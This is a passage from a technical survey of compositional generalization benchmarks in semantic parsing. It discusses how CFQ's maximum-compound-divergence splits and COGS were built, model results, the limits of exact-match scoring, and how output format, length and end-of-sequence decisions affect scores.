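Before MCD splits, researchers usually split a dataset by some visible property of the examples, such as length in SCAN's length split. Keysers and colleagues made two length splits of CFQ. In one, training queries have at most 7 clauses, and in the other, training questions have at most 19 words or other basic units. A pattern split, which follows work by Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2018), puts all examples with the same pattern on the same side. The pattern is what is left of the question or query after blanking out the names and relations. The table compares these methods on CFQ. The fourth column gives the share of test query patterns that also occur in training, and the last gives the average length of training queries divided by that of test queries.

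| Split | D_A | D_C | Query patterns seen in training | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73% | 1.01 |
| Query length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0% | 0.49 |
| Question length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Query pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Question pattern | 0.000 | 0.005 | 64% | 1.03 |
| MCD1 | 0.020 | 0.694 | 8% | 0.73 |
| MCD2 | 0.020 | 0.713 | 2% | 0.84 |
| MCD3 | 0.020 | 0.704 | 3% | 0.81 |

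The pattern splits have almost no compound divergence. In the query-pattern split, D_C is only 0.008, even though every test query has a pattern that never occurs in training. A query can have a new pattern when nearly all the smaller combinations in it occur in training, and randomly assigning tens of thousands of patterns spreads those combinations evenly over both sides. The length splits have a somewhat higher D_C, but their D_A exceeds the limit because some rules are more common in long questions than in short ones.

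The MCD splits also have new patterns and longer test queries, although nobody selected for either. They therefore test a broader range of generalization than the other splits, but failures are harder to interpret because a model may fail partly due to the longer queries. Their length ratios are still much closer to 1 than those of the length splits.

Keysers and colleagues also measured the older SCAN splits. The "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times their limit, because "jump" is much rarer in the training set than in the test set. The much easier "turn left" split has a slightly lower atom divergence (0.07) and a lower compound divergence, and its training set covers 94 percent of the data, compared with 63 percent for the "jump" split. These differences add to Lake and Baroni's explanation for the gap in scores.

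### The first results

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch: an LSTM with attention (which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the question), a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tuned the settings on a random split to avoid fitting them to the MCD test sets, and ran each experiment five times. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) lists the scores for the three MCD splits separately. All figures are mean exact-match accuracies.

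| Model | Random split | Mean of MCD splits | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 28.9% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 34.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 37.4% | 8.1% | 11.3% |

A lack of training data does not fully explain the models' low scores on high-divergence splits. On a random split they stayed above 95 percent with a tenth of the training examples, while on high-divergence splits more data helped little beyond about 80,000 examples. These scores have since been surpassed. Furrer and colleagues soon reached a mean of 40.9 percent with the largest version of T5, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters, and 42.1 percent when they also had it write a more compact form of the query.

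Keysers and colleagues then made a series of splits with target D_C values from 0 to the maximum in steps of 0.1, and at least three splits per target. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. In linear fits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.81–0.88), while the length ratios accounted for only 11–22%. They concluded that compound divergence seems to capture the core difficulty for these models, though Moisio and colleagues dispute this because they found that more diverse training data helps.

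The correlation is strong partly because the splits cover the full range from 0 to 0.7. Accuracy can still vary a great deal between splits with nearly the same divergence. The Transformer's accuracy on MCD1 is more than four times its accuracy on MCD2, although the two differ by only 0.02 in D_C. Of the three MCD splits, MCD1 also has the most query patterns in common between training and test, which may help, but three splits are too few to establish that. The models also did worse on the query-length split than its D_C of 0.176 would predict. Keysers and colleagues suggest that its longer outputs and higher atom divergence made it harder.

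On MCD1, the most common error was leaving out a clause, which happened in 43 to 49 percent of all test examples, depending on the model. For a question about a "female Spanish film producer", for instance, the best model left out the clause for "female". Wrong outputs were about 20 percent too short. All three models got the same 5,000 or so of the 12,000 test questions wrong in every run, so much of the difficulty comes from something the architectures share or from the split itself.

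One of these questions was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The correct query has one clause for the director's gender and four for the two jobs on the two films. The model's query left out the clause for editing M1. In training, questions with two verbs joined by "and" occurred 1,432 times in this frame, and those with two objects joined by "and" 909 times, but no training question had both. Keysers and colleagues think a compositional learner should be able to combine them. That seems fair here, because each "and" works the same way with or without the other.

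### Carrying the method to other data

Computing compound divergence requires knowing which rules produced each example, and questions written by people have no such rules. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses only the output, which is in a formal language with a known syntax, to create a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split. In GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography, the atoms are the individual symbols of the query language, such as `longest` and `river`, and the compounds are pairs in which one symbol applies to another, such as `longest(river)`. For Spider, a dataset of questions with SQL queries, the paper uses the query's syntax tree in a similar way.

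The formula for D_C is the same as before, but the condition on atoms is weaker. Each atom must occur at least once in training, however common it is in the test set. The algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples between the two sides until this condition holds. It then makes further swaps that increase D_C without breaking the condition, and stops when it can't find any more. The table shows the results for a version of T5 with 220 million parameters.

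| Dataset | Split | D_C | Test examples with an atom not seen in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | Random | 0.03 | 1.4% | 91.1% |
| GeoQuery | Pattern | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| GeoQuery | Length | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery | TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider | Random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider | Pattern | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider | Length | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
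| Spider | TMCD | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

The TMCD splits reach a D_C of only 0.18 or 0.19, compared with 0.7 for CFQ. These values are not directly comparable because they are based on different kinds of compound, but the GeoQuery TMCD split still lowered accuracy by 37 points compared with a random split. The length split was the hardest on both datasets even though its D_C was lower than that of the TMCD split, so compound divergence doesn't rank these splits by difficulty. Shaw and colleagues found that on length splits the model's outputs were rarely longer than the longest output in training.

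On Spider, unseen atoms account for part of the difficulty of the pattern split. Accuracy was 53.9 percent on test examples that contained an unseen atom and 61.6 percent on the rest. The TMCD condition rules out unseen atoms but allows atoms that occur only once in training. In 53 percent of the model's errors on the GeoQuery TMCD split, the correct query contained such an atom. A score on a TMCD split therefore reflects both how well a model combines familiar symbols and how well it learns a symbol from a single example, much like a score on the lexical cases of COGS.

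Other errors more clearly involved combinations. For the question "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query has `river` directly after `major`. That sequence never occurred in training, but `major` followed by `intersection` occurred 28 times, and the model wrote `intersection`. In 26 percent of the errors on this split, the first wrong symbol appeared where the correct one would have completed a three-symbol sequence to which a simple statistical model of the training outputs assigned zero probability. Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder had learned the patterns of the training outputs too closely.

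The same method works outside semantic parsing. Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024) applied it to videos of people working in their kitchens in *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. Their atoms are 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes taken from the descriptions of the clips. For example, a model might see people cutting onions and washing celery in training, but see people cutting celery only in the test. They used the formulas of Keysers and colleagues unchanged and got an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6. Their dataset has 8,766 examples, less than a twentieth the size of CFQ.

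### Different distributions or missing combinations

COGS keeps its withheld combinations out of training completely, whereas CFQ's MCD splits make the overall distribution of compounds differ between the training and test sets. Many compounds never appear in training, but others appear in both sets, and a test question may contain several new compounds or very few.

Kim and Linzen object that the resulting split may not correspond to "any principled linguistic difference". No one-sentence description says what MCD1 tests, as one can for the hedgehog case. Keysers and colleagues see this as a strength because no single visible property decides where an example goes. A model therefore can't do well just by handling longer questions, for example, and the split covers many kinds of combination at once. They printed 20 random training questions and 20 random test questions from MCD1, and the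 two lists are hard to tell apart.

The objection holds for scores on an MCD split. If a model gets 18 percent, we can't tell from the score alone which generalizations it failed to make, and a linguist could not have predicted the failures from a description of the split. The objection applies less to individual errors. CFQ has a rule graph for every question, so researchers can look up which combinations in a failed question were missing from training, as Keysers and colleagues did for "edit and direct M0 and M1". But they have to do this question by question after the model has failed, whereas COGS defines its 21 cases from the start.

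COGS does not meet the first principle of Keysers and colleagues, that atoms should be about equally common in training and testing. The word "hedgehog" is much rarer in training than in the generalization set, so a model may fail on it because it is rare rather than because its position is new. The MCD splits of CFQ largely avoid this problem because the limit on D_A keeps the rules about equally common in training and testing.

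## What exact match counts as right and wrong

Exact match compares two sequences of symbols. Suppose a test set has N sentences, y_i is the reference logical form for sentence i, and ŷ_i is the model's output. Then

EM = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

where the bracketed term is 1 if both sequences have the same symbols in the same order, and 0 otherwise. An output that lacks only its final bracket gets 0, and so does an empty one.

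Exact match takes little compute and doesn't require a person or second model to judge the answers, so any two groups that score the same outputs get the same number. It is also strict enough that a model is very unlikely to produce a correct 50-symbol formula by luck. It works best when each sentence has a single reference, which is why both datasets fix the order of clauses and the names of variables. Keysers and colleagues did this partly so that these arbitrary choices would not affect what a model has to learn. Fu and Liu still used exact match for all four of their benchmarks in 2026.

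Exact match gives every rejected output the same score, although some mean the same as the reference, some are wrong in one word or clause, and some have the wrong structure.

### Rejected outputs with the right meaning

If a model swaps the two clauses of the query for "Who directed M0?", the query still returns the same answers but counts as wrong under exact match. Keysers and colleagues counted the outputs on MCD1 that were wrong only because their clauses were reordered or repeated. These made up 1.8 percent of the test set for the LSTM, 0.6 percent for the Transformer and 1.5 percent for the Universal Transformer. Accepting them would have raised the LSTM's score from about 29 to 31 percent, so they explain very little of the models' poor performance on MCD1.

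The numbers are probably low partly because the models could learn the conventions from about 96,000 training examples. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, show how much this can matter. They had models translate English sentences into logical formulas and used a theorem prover to check whether each output and its reference entailed each other. They fine-tuned T5-Base on two versions of the formulas. In the original version, variable names were arbitrary and quantifiers (such as "there is an x") could appear in different places. The standardized version put the quantifiers first and numbered the variables from 1. They also prompted GPT-5, without fine-tuning it, with five examples of the standardized version.

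| Model | Formulas | Exact match | Equivalent according to the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | Original | 32.2% | 63.4% |
| T5-Base, fine-tuned | Standardized | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5, five examples | Standardized | 31.8% | 51.4% |

With the original formulas, exact match rejected almost half of T5-Base's equivalent outputs. With the standardized formulas, it rejected about 2 percent of T5-Base's equivalent outputs but still rejected 38 percent of GPT-5's. Five examples and a few instructions are apparently not enough to convey every convention. The same could happen on COGS or CFQ, so a prompted model's low exact-match score may partly reflect formatting.

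In COGS, a model also has to number its variables by word position, as Kim and Linzen do. Wu and colleagues object that this goes well beyond meaning. The variables in a COGS formula are bound, which means they only show which clauses are about the same thing. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that renaming them consistently doesn't change the formula's meaning, and a score that requires the original numbers measures knowledge of the notation as well as of the meaning.

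How often this leads to false rejections has to be measured for each model and each kind of sentence. In the two nesting cases of COGS, Kim and Linzen found that only 0.5 percent of errors had the right structure but the wrong numbers. Most of the outputs had stopped too early. False rejections were much more common for one type of question in SLOG, a successor to COGS published by Li and colleagues in 2023. Wei (2026) reports in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* that, on questions about the direct object of verbs like "give", T5 got 47.2 percent by plain exact match but 98.5 percent when clause order and variable names were ignored. More than half of its outputs had the right meaning in the wrong format. A fixed notation therefore doesn't guarantee that false rejections will be rare, especially for constructions that differ from the training examples.

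### Near misses and structural errors

Most rejected outputs in CFQ are wrong, but to different degrees. For "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", the model's query left out one of five clauses. For "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", the correct query matches one person who is both M0's sibling and M1's parent. The model's query added a second person, matching a sibling of M0 who was also a sibling of M1's parent. The training set had 2,331 phrases like "sibling of M0" and 1,222 like "M1's parent", but no question that began "What sibling". All three architectures got this question wrong in every run.

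Only 0.2 percent of the LSTM's outputs on the test set were malformed SPARQL, compared with 0.8 percent for the Universal Transformer and 3.0 percent for the Transformer. Most errors were therefore valid queries for a different question.

Kim and Linzen looked at near misses most closely in the COGS case that moves "bless" from the active to the passive. The Transformer got 99 percent right, and the two LSTMs got 48 and 45 percent. The table combines the five runs of each model, for 5,000 outputs per model. The last column counts both the correct outputs and the errors that kept the right structure.

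| Model | Errors | Errors with the wrong structure | Outputs with the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 49 | 39 | 99.2% |
| LSTM, one direction | 2,591 | 7 | 99.9% |
| LSTM, both directions | 2,773 | 14 | 99.7% |

If only structure counted, the LSTMs would come out slightly ahead. Their errors were typically a wrong verb, role or variable number. For "A balloon was blessed", for instance, an LSTM wrote `balloon(x_1) AND inflate.theme(x_3,x_1)`, which is the correct formula for "A balloon was inflated". Kim and Linzen take such errors as a sign that the case is one of the easier ones in COGS.

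A model that writes "inflate" instead of "bless" seems to have built the passive correctly, but the training set already has plenty of passives with other verbs. This case tests whether the model can use "bless" in a passive, so exact match correctly counts the output as wrong. However, the LSTM's score of 48 percent doesn't show that it can interpret only half of all passives.

Kim and Linzen also measured the edit distance between wrong outputs and their references, which is the number of symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the output. Over all 21 cases, the average was 11 symbols for the bidirectional LSTM, 14 for the unidirectional one and 42 for the Transformer. A clause such as `find . theme ( x _ 1 , x _ 3 )` has 12 symbols, so an average LSTM error was about as large as one missing clause. These means may not describe a typical error, because a few very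 long outputs can raise them a lot. In the nesting cases, 3 percent of all errors were more than 1,000 symbols long.

The Transformer's errors were also more often ill-formed. In 12 percent of them, the formula ended with something other than a closing bracket, compared with 0.5 percent of the LSTMs' errors. For "Paula packed", the Transformer left out only the last bracket, which a one-line program could add, but for "Emma appreciated the hedgehog" it wrote only an asterisk.

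### The arithmetic of length

Exact match requires every symbol to be right, so longer outputs have more chances to fail. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of an exact match on a reference of n symbols is pⁿ. In Kim and Linzen's experiments, correct answers on the in-distribution test set averaged 43 symbols and incorrect ones averaged 83. The longest reference in the nesting cases had 480 symbols.

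| Accuracy per symbol | 43 symbols | 83 symbols | 480 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 65% | 43% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 92% | 62% |

A model that gets 99 out of 100 symbols right would almost never get every symbol right in the longest formulas, and a small improvement in accuracy per symbol can look like a sudden jump in exact match.

Errors aren't really independent, because a decoder bases each symbol on those it has already written, so one mistake can cause others. Long formulas also tend to come from more deeply nested sentences, which are difficult for other reasons. The Transformer got 96 percent of the in-distribution test set right. If we take 43 symbols as the typical length, independent errors would give it about 91 percent on outputs of 96 symbols, but it got 13 percent on outputs longer than 95 symbols. The same calculation for the LSTM gives about 98 percent, but it got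 68. Something besides the accumulation of small independent errors must make these outputs hard.

### Semantic exact match

Wu and colleagues propose semantic exact match, a score that ignores variable names and clause order but is otherwise just as strict. A program splits the output and the reference into clauses and looks for a one-to-one mapping from the output's variables to the reference's. It renames the output's variables and compares the clauses as sets, so repeated clauses don't matter either. The output is correct if any mapping makes the sets identical.

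For example, suppose the reference is `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, which describes a sturdy table. The output `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` counts as correct, because 46 can be renamed 1. The output `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` counts as wrong, because both 46 and 7 would have to be renamed 1. It means that there is a table and something sturdy, which may not be the table.

For the COGS sentence "A rose was blessed by the baby", an LSTM wrote `*baby(x_5)` instead of `*baby(x_6)`, but still gave x_6 as the agent of the blessing. Renaming variables can't fix this error, because the formula no longer connects the baby to the blessing. If the model had written x_5 in both places, semantic exact match would have accepted the output, but plain exact match would not. Semantic exact match also treats the formulas for "A dog helped a rose" and "A rose was helped by a dog" as equal, although COGS numbers their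 variables and orders their terms differently.

For the formulas in COGS, this procedure fully tests equivalence. Wu and colleagues note that it would need changes for a language with tautologies, contradictions or statements that two variables are equal. The procedure also takes more computation than comparing strings. Ten variables allow 3.6 million one-to-one mappings, although a program can quickly rule out most of them because matching variables must occur in the same kinds of clause. Wu and colleagues' revised dataset, ReCOGS, numbers variables randomly, so a model couldn't be expected to reproduce the numbers and plain exact match would be useless.

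A theorem prover can handle richer languages, including ones with negation and nested quantifiers, but its result still depends on the choice of predicate names. Funakura and colleagues list errors such as "loud" where the reference has "loudly". A prover treats these as unrelated symbols unless someone supplies a rule that links them.

### Running the query

For CFQ, one could instead run the predicted query on Freebase and compare its answer with the correct one. This would accept every equivalent query, including those that differ by more than reordering and renaming. It would also accept many wrong queries. CFQ's yes/no questions are split almost evenly between the two answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would get about half of them right.

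The more serious problem is that running the query would hide the models' most common error, a missing clause. Each clause is a condition, and removing a condition can only add matches. If a male film director did edit and direct both M0 and M1, the query without the clause for editing M1 will still find him. So whenever the answer to a yes/no question is "yes", a query whose only error is a missing clause still gives the right answer. This can also happen with other questions. In "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", leaving out "female" changes the answer only if M3 also had a spouse who was a Spanish film producer and not female.

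COGS has no such database, so its formulas can't be run. Kim and Linzen say the dataset could be linked to one.

### Partial credit

Another option is to give credit for the parts of an output that are right. A common score for this is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the output's clauses that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's clauses that are in the output). The table applies a simple version to four possible outputs for "The baby liked the hedgehog", whose formula has four clauses. All four outputs get 0 by exact match.

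| Output | Clause F-score |
|---|---|
| Right clauses in a different order | 100% |
| Clause for the thing liked is missing | 86% |
| "cake" in place of "hedgehog" | 75% |
| The hedgehog likes the baby | 50% |

With partial credit, a model that always replaced "hedgehog" with a more familiar noun would score 75 percent on such sentences without ever using the word they test. Most of each COGS sentence is familiar by design, so most of the credit would go to the familiar part.

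Funakura and colleagues found the same weakness in a graph-matching score that works on this principle. An output gets 0.5 if it adds a detail, such as saying that a jump was high when the reference only says that there is a jump. It also gets 0.5 if it confuses who did what to whom, such as by turning the person eating into the thing eaten. On the original formulas, T5-Base had a mean F-score of 0.873, although only 63.4 percent of its outputs were equivalent to the reference.

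Credit for individual symbols would be even more generous. Of the 53 symbols in the formula for "Noah found the rose beside a bed", 36 are brackets, punctuation marks, `AND`s and other symbols that carry no information about this sentence. The visual reasoning benchmark *COGITAO* (2025) addresses a similar problem. Its main score requires every pixel of an output grid to be right, and an additional score counts only pixels outside the background, so empty space can't raise it. Another gives the share of new tasks on which the model applied a sequence of transformations from its training set instead of the correct new one. That score helps with diagnosis because it identifies a specific kind of failure, whereas an F-score only measures overlap.

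Partial credit can still be a useful supplement to exact match. Fu and Liu, for example, break logical forms into components to design a training reward, but they report their results as exact match.

### Recognizing the right query

*Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) turns CFQ into a classification task. The models read a question and a query and decide whether the two have the same meaning. Because they don't have to write the query, they can't make formatting or length errors, and models without a decoder can be tested too.

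The difficulty then depends on how the wrong queries are chosen. For the question "Did M0's founder produce M1", a query drawn at random from the dataset might be about the editors and writers of several other films. A model can reject it because the names and relations don't match, without working out how the parts of the question fit together. Kim and colleagues also collected wrong queries from the outputs of models trained on CFQ. One of these had the right relations but swapped M0 and M1, so it meant "Did M1's founder produce M0".

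They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct pair above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows results on a maximum compound divergence split they made for this purpose.

| Model | AUC, random wrong queries | AUC, wrong queries from models | Accuracy, wrong queries from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.992 | 0.831 | 82.3% |
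| Transformer, 2 layers | 1.000 | 0.879 | 83.6% |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 0.999 | 0.874 | 84.1% |

With random wrong queries, models nearly solved the task even though the compounds differed between training and test. The accuracies in the last column are also higher than the exact-match scores of 15 to 19 percent that similar models got on the original MCD splits, but a model that always answered "different" would be 75 percent accurate, because the dataset has three wrong queries for every correct one. The F-score for recognizing correct pairs, which would be 0 for such a model, was only 0.52 to 0.62.

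## How output format and length affect scores

A model may get a COGS sentence wrong because it misinterprets the sentence or because it fails to write the right meaning in the required notation. To find out how much the notation matters, Wu and colleagues changed the formulas or the training examples and retrained the same kinds of model. They used a two-layer LSTM with about 9 million parameters and a two-layer Transformer with about 4 million. They trained both from random weights and ran every experiment 20 times with different seeds.

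On the original data, their Transformer averaged 81 percent on the generalization set, higher than Kim and Linzen's 35 percent, partly because it trained without early stopping. But it got 0 percent on modified subjects, 0.4 percent on nested clauses and 8.4 percent on nested prepositional phrases.

### Redundant symbols

In a COGS variable such as `x _ 3`, only the number changes. Deleting the `x` and the `_` shortens the formula for "Noah found the rose beside a bed" from 53 symbols to 39 without affecting its meaning. The table shows how such deletions affected three lexical cases that involve names. "Lina" occurs in training only as a subject, and "Paula" only as an isolated word.

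| Model | Symbols deleted | "Lina" as object | "Paula" as object | "Paula" as subject | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 74.4% | 62.4% | 97.6% | 81.3% |
| Transformer | `x _` | 91.9% | 81.1% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| Transformer | `x _` and brackets | 86.0% | 71.2% | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| LSTM | none | 5.3% | 21.9% | 69.0% | 32.1% |
| LSTM | `x _` | 5.1% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 34.9% |
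| LSTM | `x _` and brackets | 7.2% | 24.6% | 88.1% | 39.6% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is which tokens usually follow a comma. Names appear in COGS formulas without a variable, so after a comma the model has to choose between a name and an `x`. In the training data, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most frequent name, does so 4,279 times. A model that has seen "Paula" once is therefore strongly biased towards writing `x`. When the `x` is removed, many different numbers follow commas in place of that one frequent token.

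The Transformer's gain of 19 points on "Paula" as an object is much larger than the variation between runs. The LSTM's gain of 19 points on "Paula" as a subject is less certain, because the confidence intervals before and after overlap (52 to 86 percent and 78 to 98 percent). The Transformer did worse when the brackets were also deleted, so shorter formulas were not always easier. The deletions raised the Transformer's overall score by only about 2 points and did not significantly improve the structural cases.

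### Length and depth

The structural cases have a different problem with variables. In "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", the three nouns after the verb are numbered 3, 6 and 9. Each further phrase, such as "on the floor", adds three words, so at depth 12 the last noun is numbered 39. A network trained from scratch treats each number as a separate symbol with its own vector, and has no built-in information that 39 comes after 38. The vector starts out random, and training gives it a useful value only if the symbol occurs in the training data.

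Wu and colleagues point out that naming variables by word position almost guarantees that the nesting cases contain numbers absent from the training data. Their Transformer has a similar problem because it learns a vector for each position in its inputs and outputs, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example stay untrained.

Kim and Linzen considered this explanation. They expected position-based names to help, because a model could learn that the word at position *i* goes with the symbol *i*. They also doubted that new numbers were the main obstacle, since only 0.5 percent of the errors were wrong in the numbers alone and 90.3 percent were outputs that ended too early. These counts show the models had trouble with more than the numbers, but they don't rule out the numbers as a cause, because an output that stops early may never reach the point where it needs a new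 number.

The nesting cases also require long outputs. Each extra phrase like "on the floor" adds 23 symbols to the formula, so the formula for the sentence about Ava has 77 symbols at depth 2, 146 at depth 5 and 169 at depth 6. The longest training formula has 153. Kim and Linzen's models got only a few sentences right, all with prepositional phrases at depth 3 and formulas of at most 120 symbols. Exceeding the training maximum can't fully explain the failures, because many sentences at depths 3 to 5 have formulas shorter than 153 symbols, and the models failed on nearly all of them.

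To separate the effect of length from that of nesting depth, Wu and colleagues added between 256 and 3,072 longer training examples, made by joining existing ones. They linked the formulas together and renumbered the variables to fit the new word positions. The joined examples contain high variable numbers and long outputs, but no sentence in them is more deeply nested than before. Accuracy on both nesting cases rose far above the best published results Wu and colleagues list, 25 percent for clauses and 35 percent for prepositional phrases. They concluded that the earlier failure was largely due to a lack of long training sequences.

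Bruns retrained their Transformer 20 times on a version of their revised dataset that includes the joined examples and keeps the position-based numbers. It averaged 52.4 percent on nested clauses and 40.2 percent on nested prepositional phrases. Position numbers and lengths missing from training can explain why the original scores were near zero, but the model still got about half of the sentences wrong after training on long examples. Joining examples also changes several things at once, including the numbers and the length, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

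Results on SLOG, the successor to COGS, support the same conclusion. The scores that Wei compares ignore variable names and clause order, so a model isn't penalized for numbering variables differently as long as it does so consistently. T5's score still fell from 93.1 percent at depth 3 to 16.6 percent at depths 5 to 12 for prepositional phrases, and from 60.9 to 5.3 percent for clauses.

Wei's own system got 100 percent at all these depths. Its network gives each word a grammatical type, and fixed rules derive the formula from the types. The network therefore never writes a variable number or decides where an output ends. This fits the view that writing long formulas causes much of the trouble. But the system also differs from T5 in its architecture and in what it learns from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the output format.

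### Deciding when to stop

At each step, a decoder either adds content or ends the output by writing an end-of-sequence symbol. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* therefore divides the problem of longer outputs into producing the right content and stopping in the right place. Exact match requires both. To test content alone, the paper uses an oracle evaluation, which prevents the model from stopping and then cuts its output at the best place. The paper also compares ordinary models with models trained without an end-of-sequence symbol.

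The first experiment used strings of nested brackets, with test strings about ten times longer than the training strings. The score measured how often an LSTM strongly favoured the correct closing bracket. Networks trained with the end symbol scored 60 to 68 percent, depending on the maximum nesting depth, and those trained without it scored 86 to 98 percent. According to the paper, a network that has to predict the end tracks its position in the string. Its internal states then change with position even where position is irrelevant, and in longer strings they move into regions not covered in training.

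On SCAN, the paper varied the length limit that separates training outputs from test outputs. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) repeated this experiment but changed how Transformers represent position. The usual absolute encoding gives each place in a sequence its own vector. A relative encoding instead represents the distance between two symbols, which for neighbouring symbols is the same at the end of a long sequence as at the beginning. The table gives exact-match accuracy for five of the limits, with the earlier paper's results in the first three rows.

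| Model | Limit 22 | Limit 26 | Limit 27 | Limit 33 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End symbol in training | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| End symbol in training, oracle | 53% | 76% | 74% | 77% | 97% |
| No end symbol, oracle | 58% | 82% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 29% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

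With a limit of 40, an ordinary model scored 0 percent when it chose where to stop and 97 percent when the oracle chose for it. The model could therefore write nearly all the content, but its exact-match score of 0 didn't reflect this. The models with relative positions chose their own stopping points and still solved the test completely at most limits from 27 upwards.

At Lake and Baroni's original limit of 22, relative positions raised the score only to 20 percent. About 80 percent of those test commands use the template missing from training, so a model that failed on these and got the rest right would score about 20 percent. Csordás and colleagues also conclude that combining rules in unseen ways remains difficult after relative positions have largely removed the stopping problem.

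Relative positions helped less on CFQ and COGS. On a length split of CFQ, they raised the standard Transformer from 57 to 64 percent and the Universal Transformer from 77 to 81 percent. On COGS, the standard Transformer rose from 80 to 81 percent. T5 also uses relative positions, but Wu and colleagues list it at 0 percent on nested clauses and 9 percent on nested prepositional phrases. One likely reason is that COGS formulas contain word positions as symbols. A relative encoding can help the model handle position 39 in a sequence, but the model still has to write the number 39. SCAN has only six output actions, so longer commands never need a new symbol.

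### Modified subjects

In the modifier case, the sentences are not especially long, but the numbers appear in unfamiliar places. "The bottle on the table shattered" has the formula

`*bottle(x_1); *table(x_4); bottle.nmod.on(x_1,x_4) AND shatter.theme(x_5,x_1)`

In training, only objects have modifiers. At least three words come before a modified noun, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", so the first number in an `nmod` clause is never lower than 3. When the subject is modified instead, that number has to be 1. The `nmod` clause also has to come immediately after the last semicolon, where it never appears in training. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the original formulas never put it there.

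They tried three ways of making these numbers and positions familiar. The first moves a modified object to the front of the sentence in 5 percent of the training examples that have a prepositional phrase and an object. The second inserts one to three filler words ("um"), which shift all the later numbers. The third adds participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in 15 percent of training examples. These phrases get their own label in the formula, `acl`, except in an easier version that reuses `nmod`.

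| Change to the training data | LSTM, modified subjects | Transformer, modified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects moved to the front, filler words | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases labelled `nmod` | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that the variable names caused most of the stagnation on this case. The first two changes support a weaker conclusion. They make the low numbers familiar while keeping modified subjects out of training, and about 80 percent of the Transformer's answers were still wrong. The participial phrases introduce new numbers but also show the model that a subject can have a modifier, and in the easier version they use the label that the test requires. The jump to 83 and 89 percent therefore comes at least partly from direct evidence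 about the structure that COGS was designed to withhold.

Bruns's analysis shows that many of the remaining errors concern meaning. On the version of the revised dataset with position-based numbers, the Transformer got 19.7 percent of the modified subjects right. Bruns examined sentences with a single verb and an agent to its left, and looked only at outputs with exactly one wrong clause. In 765 of 767 such outputs, the wrong clause was the one that names the agent, and in 740 of those 765 the model had chosen the noun closest to the verb. In "The cat on the mat ate a cake", this error would make the mat the agent, and renaming variables can't repair it. The analysis leaves out outputs with several errors, which were also common.

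Bruns then tested modifiers on recipients, as in "Emma gave the girl in the house a cake". The Transformer averaged only 13 percent over ten runs, which varied widely. A tendency to pick the nearest noun can explain this failure. Unfamiliar numbers can't, because "girl" and "house" have the numbers 3 and 6, the same as "cake" and "plate" in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". Adding sentences with modified recipients to the training data did not significantly improve accuracy on modified subjects.

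Wei's system scored 100 percent on 20 of the 21 COGS cases and 0 percent on modified subjects. Its network writes no formulas, so output format cannot be the reason for the zero. Whether the training data give a learner enough reason to expect modified subjects is a separate question.

### ReCOGS and its random variable names

Wu and colleagues combined several of their changes in a revised dataset, ReCOGS. They deleted the `x` and `_`, added 15,360 joined examples, moved some modified objects to the front and inserted filler words, but left out the participial phrases. ReCOGS has 135,547 training examples, and its test and generalization sets are the same size as in COGS.

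They also made the formulas more uniform. Names now have variables like other nouns, so `Mia(4)` and `Mia(5)` can be two people called Mia. Every noun comes before the verbs, and each verb has a clause separate from those for its roles. Finally, they replaced the word positions with random numbers and made five differently numbered versions of each original example. "A dog tried to sleep" could have these formulas in COGS and ReCOGS:

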